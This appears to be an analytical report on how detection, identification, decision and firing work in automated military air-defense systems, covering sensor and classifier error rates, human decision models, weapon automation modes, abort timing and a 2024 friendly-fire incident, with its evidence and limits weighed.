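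A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that a friendly aircraft is there, although the system can attach the reply to the wrong track when the sky is crowded. A civilian reply is weaker evidence because it is easier to imitate.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems cannot positively identify a foe. An aircraft may fail to give a valid reply because it is hostile, because its transponder is broken or switched off, because the crew loaded the wrong key, or because the aircraft's own body blocks the antenna. Airliners have no key for the encrypted modes. Forces have shot down friendly aircraft that gave no valid reply.

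The likelihood that an aircraft that fails to reply is hostile depends on the share of all approaching aircraft that are hostile. Suppose that 1,000 aircraft approach a ship over several months, of which 990 are friendly and 10 hostile. If 2 percent of the friendly aircraft fail to reply and the hostile ones never do, about 20 friendly and 10 hostile aircraft will be silent, so only a third of the silent aircraft are hostile. If half of all the aircraft were hostile, as might happen during a large attack, 98 percent of the silent ones would be. The equipment works equally well in both cases, so a crew that is wrong about how many hostile aircraft to expect will also misjudge how likely a silent one is to be hostile.

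### Recognizing objects in images

Cameras can show what kind of object is present, and software increasingly does the first sorting of their images. Developers train a neural network on images in which people have marked the objects. The network then marks likely objects in new images and scores each one, and the software keeps those that score above a threshold, much as a radar does with echoes. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, such software on Ukrainian drones can lock on to targets up to 2 kilometers away, and developers can retrain it quickly as conditions change.

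Retraining matters because a network's accuracy can fall sharply when images differ from those it learned from, even if only in landscape, season, camera angle or kind of camouflage. Its confidence score may stay high even as its accuracy falls. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked the network's scores on similar images.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military footage that none of them could have encountered in training. The footage comprised 3,316 frames from 80 videos recorded in France and Norway, showing people, cars, vans and armored vehicles, some partly hidden by trees or rain. The study measured average precision, a score out of 100 percent that reflects both the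 share of objects a detector finds and how few false alarms it raises.

The best detector scored 29.3 percent when a marked box had to overlap the true one by at least half of their combined area. On a stricter measure, no detector exceeded 10 percent for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels in aerial images. Additional training on civilian drone footage raised the best detector's score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8 percent but lowered its score on images taken from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9 percent.

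These scores probably understate how useful the detectors would be, because a box that left out a tank's gun barrel lost marks even though the detector had found the tank. However, the test counted all vehicles as one class, so a detector did not need to distinguish a tank from a van. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the effect of camera angle is hard to separate from the effects of location and weather. The study also provides little evidence about military systems trained on military images, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial.

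Small objects are harder to detect accurately, and waiting until they appear larger leaves less time to act. Through a camera with a 20-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, a 7-meter vehicle seen from the side spans fewer than 32 pixels beyond about 400 meters. A drone flying toward it from that distance at 20 meters per second would reach it in 20 seconds. A zoom lens would make the vehicle appear larger, but the narrower view would make it harder to find.

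*SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detectors, found that the ranking of detectors changed when the images came from outside the training conditions, and that larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy than smaller ones. A military that tests only on familiar terrain could therefore buy the wrong detector. Software can check whether incoming images differ from the training data, but in an engagement its warning is useful only if it arrives before the weapon fires. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examined such tools for speed as well as effectiveness.

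### Project Maven in Ukraine

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video, is a prominent reported case of this failure. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Maven's image models were trained mainly on data from the war in Afghanistan. The models helped little when the American military used them to monitor refugee movements after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the program added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

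ARI takes this account second-hand from *Inside Project Maven and AI-Powered Warfare with Katrina Manson*, a CSIS interview with the journalist. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed people who built and used the Maven Smart System, a later version that helps soldiers find and choose targets. Soldiers told her that an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed, and that they had worked with the developers to improve it. Their first-hand account of a similar failure makes the Ukraine account more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

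It also shows that a person can notice a problem with the model. The soldiers did so in a program with a 90-day development cycle. In an engagement lasting seconds, they might still notice one but could not retrain the model.

### People and machines at the screen

A radar's computer can check every cell on every sweep, while a person's attention fades during a long watch. But a person can recognize that a line of false detections follows the edge of a storm, or that a track began where an airliner was due. A naval weapons text published by FAS notes that operators can also adjust how the computer tracks, for example when the standard settings are poorly suited to the conditions.

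Evidence on whether algorithms or humans detect threats better in video is mixed. Lawfare, drawing on Manson's book about Maven, describes an early raid in which an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of the system's detections at that stage were wrong. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80 percent accuracy after a week of combat trials. The two accounts may cover different places, objects or ways of counting errors, so neither gives a general error rate. In later tests, Maven reportedly identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, though these percentages do not account for how long each took.

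ARI estimates that people need at least roughly 3 seconds to take in a changing scene and benefit meaningfully from more time, up to about 7 seconds. It cites research that includes a laboratory study of drivers. Radar operators have different training and displays, so the figures may not apply to them exactly, but 7 seconds would use up most of the 9.5-second decision window against the faster hypothetical missile. A machine can save some of that time by pointing the operator to the threat, although a false detection would draw their attention away from it.

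The person deciding how to respond may see a track as a single symbol with a speed, a heading and a label such as "unknown" or "hostile". The position has an error, the label may be based on a missing reply or an image score, and a coasting track shows a predicted position that no sensor has just confirmed. If the display omits these details, a track built from two uncertain echoes can look the same as one built from twenty good ones.

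## Cognition: identifying the target and deciding

Once a track is on the screen, a person or a program has to work out what the object is and what to do about it. Most of the time this takes is spent interpreting ambiguous evidence, which a faster computer does not make clearer. Human reflexes account for very little of the time.

### Reacting and choosing

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured how quickly 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 could click a mouse when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for delays in the screen and the mouse. Each year of age added about half a millisecond. Woods and colleagues estimated the movement time with a separate finger-tapping test and put the time needed to detect the bull's-eye at about 131 milliseconds. The faster of the two hypothetical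 missiles, at 850 meters per second, travels about 180 meters in 213 milliseconds.

The participants knew what would appear and had only one response to make. When people have to choose between responses they take longer, by an amount that the psychologist W. E. Hick described in 1952. Hick's law is usually written:

RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

Here RT is the reaction time and n is the number of equally likely alternatives. The constant a is the time taken to see the signal and move, and b is the extra time for each doubling of n + 1. The added 1 is often taken to represent the possibility that no signal comes.

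Suppose a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, which are invented but plausible values. An operator then needs 0.35 seconds with one possible response, 0.5 seconds with three, and 0.65 seconds with seven.

Usher, Olami and McClelland propose to explain the logarithm with a model in which evidence for each alternative accumulates separately and the first alternative to reach a set level is chosen. With more alternatives, a wrong one is more likely to be ahead by chance. To stay equally accurate, a person must therefore wait for more evidence, and the required level rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of alternatives.

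Training can weaken the effect. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which the number of choices made no difference to well-trained people. Even without training, going from one response to seven adds only 0.3 seconds in the example, about 3 percent of the 9.5-second decision window against the faster missile. But in these experiments each signal has a known correct response, whereas a warship's crew may not know whether they are looking at a missile, even if they have rehearsed their response to one well.

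### Trading accuracy for speed

Psychologists often describe decisions under uncertainty with a drift-diffusion model. In this model, a running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts toward the correct answer at an average rate A, while random noise of strength c pushes it up and down. The person decides "hostile" if the total reaches the bound at +z first, or "not hostile" if it first reaches the bound at −z.

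*Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* gives formulas equivalent to these:

error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2Az/c²))

mean decision time = (z/A) × tanh(Az/c²)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. In the table, the drift and the noise are both 1, and only the bound changes.

| Evidence bound | Mean decision time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
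| 0.5 | 0.23 units | 73% |
| 1 | 0.76 units | 88% |
| 2 | 1.93 units | 98% |
| 3 | 2.99 units | 99.8% |

Lowering the bound from 1 to 0.5 cuts the average decision time by about 70 percent but more than doubles the error rate, from 12 to 27 percent. The units are arbitrary, but if one unit of time were 4 seconds, the average decision would shorten from about 3 seconds to 0.9. At the high end of the table, raising the bound by one unit adds about one unit of time and cuts errors roughly sevenfold.

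Better evidence makes decisions faster and more accurate. With the bound at 1, doubling the drift shortens the average decision from 0.76 units to 0.48 and raises accuracy from 88 to 98 percent. Halving the original drift, as an ambiguous object might, lengthens the decision to 0.92 units and lowers accuracy to 73 percent. A clearer display may therefore help a crew more than an order to hurry.

Expectations also affect the crew's decisions. Suppose a warning of attack makes the crew start at 0.5, halfway to the "hostile" bound at 1. They then miss 3 percent of hostile objects instead of 12, but they label 36 percent of harmless objects hostile, up from 12. This starting point is right if hostile objects are about 2.7 times as common as harmless ones. If the warning was wrong, the crew will make many more mistakes and make them sooner.

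The model fits a wide range of simple decisions, and the trade-off between speed and accuracy appears in monkeys, rodents and insects. But *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model* describes results that the model cannot explain if hurrying changes only the bound. The formulas also assume that evidence arrives at a steady rate, whereas a radar picture may improve as the object approaches. They give averages, and some decisions take much longer than average, so a crew whose mean decision time fits within the window will still sometimes run out of time.

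### Recognizing a familiar situation

An officer on a warship rarely uses the textbook method of making a decision, which is to identify every option, choose and weight the criteria, rate each option on each criterion and add up the results. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, call this approach unrealistic for rapid decisions. They draw instead on recognition-primed decision, the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experienced people decide.

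In Klein's model, an expert notices that the situation resembles one they have met before. The match brings to mind what the other side probably wants, which cues to watch, what should happen next and a response that worked last time. If the case is simple, the expert acts on that response. In a harder case, they first imagine carrying it out and look for problems. If they find one, they adjust the response or imagine the next most typical one. They consider options one at a time and take the first that seems good enough.

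Some evidence for this comes from a study of 14 real incidents involving the combat information centers of Aegis cruisers, American warships with an integrated air-defense system. According to Hutchins and colleagues, analysts found 183 decisions, of which 103 were judgments about what was happening. The officers reached about 87 percent of those judgments by matching features of the situation to past experience. For the other 13 percent, they built a causal explanation that made sense of incomplete or conflicting facts. They compared several options in 5 percent of the 80 decisions about what to do. Twenty of the 80 were meant to settle the incident, and the rest were attempts to get more information, manage resources or reach a better position.

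These figures describe how officers decide, not how often they are right, and they depend on how the analysts classified each decision. Recognition works well when a familiar pattern reliably indicates one kind of object, but many patterns in air defense do not. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as no threat and one below 10,000 feet as a possible threat, but many aircraft fly in between. An aircraft that slows down at low altitude may be doing so to get better targeting information or for a harmless reason. An officer with complete data would use about twelve such variables, and two or three are not enough to determine whether an aircraft is a threat.

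An expert can also keep the first match after the evidence has changed. In Klein's model, a recognized pattern comes with expectations, and an expert who sees them fail can reconsider. But the expert has to notice the failure. Someone who expects an attacking aircraft to descend, and who misremembers its last altitude, may read a climb as a descent and become more confident in the wrong identification.

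### The US Navy's experiments

The US Navy began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the captain of the USS Stark did not engage an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which then hit his ship with missiles. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew mistook for an attacker. Telling crews to be quicker or slower to fire would have made one of these mistakes less likely and the other more likely.

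Hutchins and colleagues describe an experiment that measured how officers performed with the displays of the time. Twelve active-duty officers worked in six pairs, each with a commanding officer and a tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons and sensors for the captain. They worked in a laboratory version of a cruiser's combat information center, while other Navy personnel played four supporting roles. Each pair completed four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 objects that needed attention, plus background traffic. The researchers deliberately made the identity and intent of the objects unclear.

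The researchers counted errors that could have led to deaths or serious political embarrassment. Across the six teams and four scenarios, the mean was 14, with a range from 9 to 22. The officers carried out only about half the actions that their rules of engagement required. Three Navy experts who ranked the error counts agreed closely.

Most of the errors were omissions. Officers let an approaching aircraft get close enough to fire without taking defensive action, or they failed to give a required warning. A separate group of errors came from losing track of the situation. Of these, 29 percent were incorrect warnings, many to aircraft still inside their own country's airspace. Only two cases, or 3 percent, were engagements. Both counted as errors because the officers had skipped steps such as identifying or warning the aircraft, not necessarily because they should have held fire.

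Hutchins and colleagues attribute many of the errors to limited attention and memory. The displays gave current values as text, so an officer could tell that track 7022, now at 10,000 feet, was descending quickly only by remembering that it had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier. Officers might cycle through three or four tracks in that minute. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, add that officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and sometimes attached one aircraft's history to another. Since every scenario was demanding, the experiment cannot show how many of these errors the same officers would have made with more time.

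For a second experiment, the team built a display so that officers would have less of this to remember. It plotted each track's altitude and distance over time, along with the range of the track's weapons and of the ship's. One panel listed planned responses and when to make them. Another showed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was still unknown, and what an officer would have to assume to accept it. The designers chose not to automate the decision.

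Eight expert teams each completed two scenarios with the new display and two without it, in a balanced order. Morrison and colleagues stopped each team at set moments to ask which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams identified significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenario when they had the display. Late in the scenario the results did not clearly differ, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams also took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats when they had the display.

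The experiment had only eight teams and tested the whole display at once, so it cannot establish which panel helped. It also does not show that the display would prevent a mistaken attack. Officers thought the evidence panel would help them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the measured gains were in noticing threats and defending against them. Still, the experienced officers did better when a machine organized the evidence and left the decision to them. In drift-diffusion terms, the display probably increased the drift.

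### Ranking threats and applying rules

A computer can store every past altitude of every track, so it doesn't have this memory problem. It can also take over part of the judgment, starting with deciding which object to deal with first.

The simplest ranking uses geometry. If r is an object's position relative to the ship and v is its relative velocity, and both stay on a straight course, the time until their closest approach is:

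t = −(r · v) ÷ |v|²

Putting t into |r + vt| gives the distance between them at that moment. The table applies this to three hypothetical objects.

| Object | Distance now | Speed | Closest approach | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 5 km | 50 m/s | 0 km | 100 s |
| Missile | 27 km | 850 m/s | 0 km | 32 s |
| Aircraft | 30 km | 250 m/s | 12 km | 110 s |

Sorting by time to arrival puts the missile ahead of the drone, even though the drone is closer. This is the right order if both are hostile. A fuller system might add points for a missing identification reply, a known radar signal or a course from a launch area. An ordinary processor can do these sums for hundreds of tracks in well under a second.

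One human error in the Navy's first experiment was to dismiss an aircraft because it had passed its closest point, although it was still near enough to launch a missile. A program that ranked aircraft only by time until closest approach would make the same error. It would also give an airliner flying straight toward the ship the same rank as a bomber on the same path, because the formula doesn't include identity. In the Navy's second experiment, officers asked to be able to override the computer's priorities and threat assessments.

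Fixed engagement rules turn measurements into a decision about whether to fire. A hypothetical rule is to fire at any object that is moving faster than 300 meters per second, is within 10 kilometers, will pass within 500 meters of the ship and has not given a valid friendly reply. The program checks each condition almost instantly, and because the rule is fixed, its designers can easily test it against cases they can think of.

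A rule that classifies aircraft as threats when their measured speed exceeds 300 meters per second can make mistakes because the measurements contain errors. Suppose a harmless aircraft is flying at 290 meters per second, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 meters per second. The measured speed will be above the limit about 16 percent of the time. Requiring three measurements in a row above the limit cuts this to 0.4 percent if the errors are independent. But waiting for the extra measurements takes time, just as it does when a radar starts a track.

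Automated systems have to trade speed against accuracy just as people do, so their designers must decide how much evidence is enough. Automation removes the seconds a person spends reading a display and remembering what it showed before, but not the seconds spent waiting for the next radar measurement.

### Learned classifiers and rare targets

A learned classifier gets its rule from examples. In the simplest kind, the program multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. During training, it adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels people gave to past cases. A neural network does this in many layers and can pick up combinations of cues that nobody specified. A trained network of moderate size can typically score an image in milliseconds to tens of milliseconds on suitable hardware.

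An accurate classifier can still raise mostly false alarms when few tracks are hostile. Suppose 1 track in 200 is hostile, and a classifier correctly labels 99 percent of hostile tracks and 99 percent of the others. Out of 20,000 tracks, it would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 199 of the 19,900 others, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

| | Labeled hostile | Labeled not hostile |
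|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile tracks | 99 | 1 |
| 19,900 other tracks | 199 | 19,701 |

The classifier labels 298 tracks hostile, and 99 of them, about 33 percent, are hostile. The other two-thirds are mislabeled because harmless tracks are so common that 1 percent of them outnumber all the hostile ones. If the 20,000 tracks arrived over 100 days, the crew would see about three hostile labels a day, and two would be false.

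A label of "not hostile" is far more reliable, as it is wrong for only 1 track in 19,702. A classifier like this one could therefore clear most of the traffic and leave a person to examine the remaining 298 tracks, as long as that person has time and avoids automation bias, the tendency to simply accept each label.

If a second check is also 99 percent accurate, and its errors are unrelated to the first classifier's, about 98 percent of the tracks that both label hostile will be hostile. But unrelated errors are hard to get. If a radar track has the wrong altitude, two programs that use it will both go wrong, and so will a person looking at it. Without a second check, the classifier would have to mislabel at most about 1 in 20,000 harmless tracks for 99 percent of its hostile labels to be right.

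The reliability of a hostile label, like that of a missing identification reply, depends on how common hostile tracks are. In a large attack where half of all tracks are hostile, 99 percent of the hostile labels from a classifier that is 99 percent accurate on both kinds of track would be correct. Firing automatically on those labels might be reasonable during the attack but reckless a week later, when hostile tracks are rare. A human officer with the same accuracy would raise the same proportion of false alarms.

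### Cummings's judgment and what has changed

In 2017 Cummings argued that computers could match or beat people at some tasks based on skills and rules, but that people were better at tasks involving judgment and high uncertainty. She called data-driven algorithms brittle because they were not guaranteed to work in situations even slightly different from those in their training data. She thought it would be several years before a drone could decide whether a specific target met the criteria for releasing a weapon.

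Part of her evidence is now out of date. She cited programs that correctly named objects 60 to 70 percent of the time when choosing among 1,000 categories, and the best programs have since reached about 90 percent on the standard test of that size. But the brittleness seems to have persisted, since publicly available detectors scored low on unfamiliar military footage in the 2026 test by Liezenga and colleagues.

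Machines have moved beyond routine flying most visibly in air combat. In a 2020 contest held by the American defense research agency DARPA, software from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The software had learned its maneuvers from an enormous number of practice fights, not from rules written by people. But the simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can provide.

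DARPA and the US Air Force announced in 2024 that software had flown a real aircraft, the X-62A (a modified F-16), in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots were aboard and did not have to take over. DARPA and the Air Force did not reveal who had won, so their announcement shows that the software could fly a dogfight safely, but not that it was better than a pilot.

Trials in 2025 added longer ranges and a live weapon. In June the Swedish aircraft maker Saab reported that software from the German company Helsing had flown a Gripen E fighter in beyond-visual-range combat exercises, including one against another real Gripen. The software also signaled to the pilot when to fire. In December an uncrewed Australian MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile after the crew of a separate command aircraft authorized the shot.

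These trials weaken the idea that machines can manage only what someone has reduced to rules, because a dogfight changes constantly and the opponent tries to be unpredictable. In all of them, though, the software already had the information that the other aircraft was the opponent, or received it from its operators. It did not have to distinguish a bomber from an airliner with a broken transponder. Cummings considered that sort of ambiguity decisive for releasing a weapon.

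Success in a dogfight is therefore weak evidence about identification. A machine may turn and aim faster than any pilot and still be wrong about which aircraft to attack. A convincing test of identification would include civilian traffic, jammed or missing sensor data, and an enemy who had studied the software and was trying to fool it. It would also need enough encounters to measure rare mistakes. If a program attacked 1 in 10,000 harmless aircraft, a trial with 100 harmless aircraft would have about a 99 percent chance of ending without a mistake.

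## Action: firing, checking the result and stopping

After a crew decides to fire, the weapon still takes time to reach the threat. The hypothetical ship's interceptor takes 7 seconds to fly 5 kilometers and nearly a minute to fly 40. In that time the crew may learn that the interceptor missed or that they fired at the wrong thing. Their options then depend on the weapon and how they set it up beforehand.

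### From launch to impact

The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System* describes how Patriot, a ground-based missile system, engages a target. A computer in the battery's control station sends a launch command to one of the launchers by cable or radio. The missile then runs a series of checks, and its motor does not ignite if any check finds a fault. After launch, the radar finds the missile and opens a two-way data link with it. The computer steers the missile close to the target. There, the missile's seeker picks up radar energy reflecting off the target and relays the signal to the ground. Shortly before interception, the missile arms a fuse that sets off the warhead near the target.

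A nearby explosion may only break up an incoming ballistic missile or knock it off course, so the newer PAC-3 missile hits the target directly.

Defense Industry Daily's *Serious Dollars for AEGIS Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD)* describes versions of the SM-2, a missile fired from warships, that home on the reflection of a radar beam from the ship. The ship has to keep the beam on the target until the missile reaches it, which limits how many targets the ship can engage at once. But if the crew regret a shot, they may be able to make the missile miss by taking the beam off the target.

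### Looking before a second shot

After an attempted interception, the crew check whether the target has disappeared, slowed down or started to fall. Debris can also produce echoes, so this check may take several seconds. If the target is still coming, they fire again, a sequence known as shoot-look-shoot.

To have time for a second shot, the defenders must take the first one earlier. In the invented example, the slower missile covers 2 kilometers while the interceptor flies out to the last safe interception point at 5 kilometers, so they must launch the second interceptor when the missile is 7 kilometers away. The missile covers another 1.4 kilometers during the 5-second check on the first shot, so the first interception must happen at 8.4 kilometers. That means launching the first interceptor when the missile is almost 12 kilometers away. The same steps give the distance for a third shot.

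| Shots the crew want time for | Missile's distance at first launch | Time to decide on first launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 km | 64 s |
| 2 | 11.8 km | 47 s |
| 3 | 18.4 km | 23 s |

A fourth shot would require a launch before the missile came over the horizon. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success and the shots are independent, two shots raise the chance of stopping the missile to 91 percent and three to 97. But a crew that spends 50 seconds confirming that the object is hostile no longer has time for a second shot.

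The crew could instead fire two interceptors together. That also gives a 91 percent chance and leaves nearly the full 64 seconds for the decision, but it always uses two interceptors, whereas shoot-look-shoot uses 1.3 on average. Against the faster missile, which leaves no time for a second look, firing two together is the only way to use both. The 91 percent figure is too high if both interceptors follow the same faulty track. Firing together also removes the pause between shots, when the crew might notice that they had misidentified the target.

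### How crews set four defensive systems

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defense. According to *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a US Navy training text, the gun's program in automatic mode selects a threat, fires at it and checks whether it has been destroyed. In manual mode, the program stops at a "recommend fire" indication, and an operator has to fire the gun. The operator can also override the system to stop an engagement. RTX's *Last line of defense* adds that the Block 1B version has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it.

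The Phalanx gun largely combines firing with checking the result. As FAS explains, it tracks both the incoming target and its own outgoing rounds, so it can correct its aim during a burst. General Dynamics' *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System* (2024) lists a top rate of 4,500 shots a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire at that rate.

On ships without Aegis, the Ship Self-Defense System can coordinate Phalanx with missiles, jamming and decoys. According to the same training text, the system can recommend an engagement or, in automatic mode, carry one out. A crew might reasonably let it launch decoys automatically but require a person to approve missile launches, since a decoy launched in response to a harmless aircraft is unlikely to hurt anyone.

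Many larger warships carry Aegis, which the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) calls a total weapon system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can search, track and guide missiles at the same time. How much Aegis does without a person's approval depends largely on instructions that the crew enter in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. The U.S. Navy's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship manuals, describes people using doctrine to select a combat system's automated reactions to threats. A crew might, hypothetically, instruct the system to engage any object approaching from the east faster than 600 meters per second and to wait for approval in every other case.

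People also have to ready the ship to fire. According to an undated Navy training slide in FAS's *Battle Group Operations*, no weapon can fire from weapon posture 3, 2 or 1 until operators change the system's mode. Once the ship is ready, the crew can still break off an engagement with one target or order all firing to stop.

Patriot has separate settings for identifying a target and for engaging it. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual *FM 44-15-1* lists automatic and manual modes for identification, and automatic and semiautomatic modes for engagement. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the operator as in the loop during semiautomatic engagement and on the loop during automatic engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

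If identification is set to manual and engagement to automatic, labeling a track hostile could amount to ordering an attack, even if the operator thinks they are only labeling it.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, criticizes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, because operators have few points at which they can influence an engagement without taking it over. A crew may want the machine to handle ballistic missiles, which leave little time, while they judge each aircraft themselves. If the system lets them automate the two separately, they can respond quickly enough to missiles without also handing over decisions about aircraft.

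The fourth kind of system protects vehicles. Trophy, an Israeli active protection system, uses radars around a tank to detect incoming rockets and missiles. Breaking Defense explains that Trophy's computer has to sort threats from bullets and birds in a fraction of a second. The system warns the crew of a threat, but fires a countermeasure only if the threat is likely to hit the vehicle.

The crew control the system before it fires. Leonardo DRS's *Trophy Active Protection System* mentions protection zones that users define, and the *Trophy datasheet* mentions safety zones for friendly troops on the ground. Someone must set those zones for where the soldiers are and change them when the soldiers move. The crew can switch the system off beforehand but have no time to cancel a shot at a nearby grenade. Even a successful interception can leave damage, as the Pentagon's test office warns in DOT&E's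 *Active Protection Systems (APS) Program*, so the crew still have to check their vehicle and themselves afterwards.

### The point of no recall

Every engagement has a last moment when ordering a stop or pressing a stop button can still prevent the harm.

A gun's rounds cannot be recalled once they leave the barrel. Suppose a gun fires 75 rounds a second at a target 1 kilometer away, and the rounds average 1,000 meters per second. When the gun stops firing, about 75 rounds are still in the air. If the operator takes a quarter of a second to press the stop button, the gun fires about 19 more in that time. Stopping a burst halfway may therefore spare a second target, but it probably won't spare the first.

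A crew can stop an interceptor for longer if it has a working data link. They may be able to destroy it or stop guiding it, although an unguided missile can still fly on and hit something. If they need 5 seconds after launch to notice the mistake and 1 second to send the command, they have about 1 second to spare on the 7-second flight and about 51 seconds on the 40-kilometer shot. Long shots are therefore easier to abort, as long as new information arrives during the flight. Aborting is risky, because the crew may not have time to fire again if the object turns out to be hostile.

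The wording of an order to stop also matters. In American air-defense orders, "cease fire" prevents further shots but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" also means keeping those missiles from hitting their targets, if the equipment allows it. "Abort" can be confusing because Wikipedia's *Multiservice tactical brevity code* defines it as ending an attack before weapons release, while Hawley uses it for stopping a missile in flight.

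A friendly-fire incident in December 2024 shows how late a stop order can be. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired SM-2 missiles at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea within about a minute. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio and word of a possible mistake spread, but investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break engage, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The first missile hit a jet after its crew had ejected, and the second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet and exploded in the water. By the end of that delay, an order could have prevented further launches but could not have affected either missile.

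Reports do not establish whether anyone stopped the second missile. Fox News reported that month that the Navy was looking into whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", but did not say who or what deactivated it. The jet's crew had been maneuvering to escape and saw the missile's motor burn out, so it may simply have missed. The incident is therefore poor evidence that an abort can work under pressure.

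U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser among the causes. In the Navy, this term means crew members speaking up firmly when they think a superior is making a mistake. A stop function depends on such people because the person with authority to use it may be the last to recognize the error.

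An attack drone that has lost its link may pass the point of no recall much earlier than a gun or an interceptor. ARI notes that autonomy lets a weapon continue its mission when an enemy jams its communications, but that people then cannot recall it. If a drone flying at 20 meters per second loses its link 10 kilometers from its target and is programmed to continue, it passes the point of no recall 500 seconds before it strikes. A school bus could stop beside the target in that time, and the operator could not recall the drone even if another sensor showed the bus.

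Designers can program the drone to turn back or land when the link fails, or to attack only if it receives a fresh approval near the target. Both rules preserve a person's ability to stop the attack, but they also let an enemy prevent it by jamming the link. They may suit a drone attacking a distant target, where failing to strike may mean only a missed opportunity, but not an interceptor, which could leave a ship undefended if it gave up whenever it lost its link.

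### Choosing the mode hours earlier

Against the fastest threats, a person's main decision is which mode to set the weapon to, and they often make it hours before a threat appears. Suppose that at dawn a crew expects a missile attack and there are no friendly aircraft nearby, so the crew sets its weapons to fire automatically at anything fast and low. By noon the attack has not come, and friendly jets are returning to a nearby carrier. If nobody has changed the mode, the crew's decision at dawn could cause the weapons to fire on the jets.

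The military may also choose a weapon's operating mode years before an engagement. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, Hawley writes, it advised against using the automatic mode. An engineer had told him that the mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft that are easier to mistake for threats. The Army nevertheless came to rely on automatic mode after using it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, in engagements too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Success against Scuds did not show that the mode was safe around aircraft.

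Training and habit also affect the choice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They describe an Army bias toward the system and a Navy bias toward the human, and conclude that organizations can use the same technology in very different ways. The existence of a manual mode is therefore weak evidence of how much control people will have in a battle.

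A person can also give an order without knowing which mode the equipment is in. In 2003 a Patriot officer told crews to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and a battery in automatic mode fired. The same order would have been harmless in semiautomatic mode. The risk is greater when one person gives the order and another controls the mode. This can happen in a Patriot battalion because its officers and the batteries' crews work in separate shelters.

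A cautious setting also has risks. If the hypothetical ship's weapons are set so that they cannot fire, and changing the setting takes 10 seconds, the faster missile's 9.5-second decision window ends before anyone can launch. The crew would have to change the setting while still tracking the missile, or before it appeared.

Automatic modes could expire after an hour unless someone renewed them, which would force the crew to reconsider whether friendly aircraft were nearby. But a mode might expire just as an attack began, and a crew that renewed it every hour for weeks might start doing so without thinking. Displaying the mode beside every track, and announcing each change to everyone who can order fire, would help the crew remember that an automatic mode is on and would leave the defense running.

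## Why fast decision cycles push militaries toward automation

Crews set weapons to automatic when they expect an attack too fast for them to judge. The other three common arguments for automation are that there are too many targets for the people available, that jamming cuts the link to the operator, and that a rival with a faster decision cycle will win. Each argument supports automating a different part of the loop, so one that justifies an automatic gun on a warship may not justify a machine that picks buildings to bomb.

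The threat imposes the deadline if a missile would hit the ship while the person took another minute to decide. An attacker who would only lose an opportunity by waiting has chosen to work within seconds and could choose to take longer.

### Threats that leave no time

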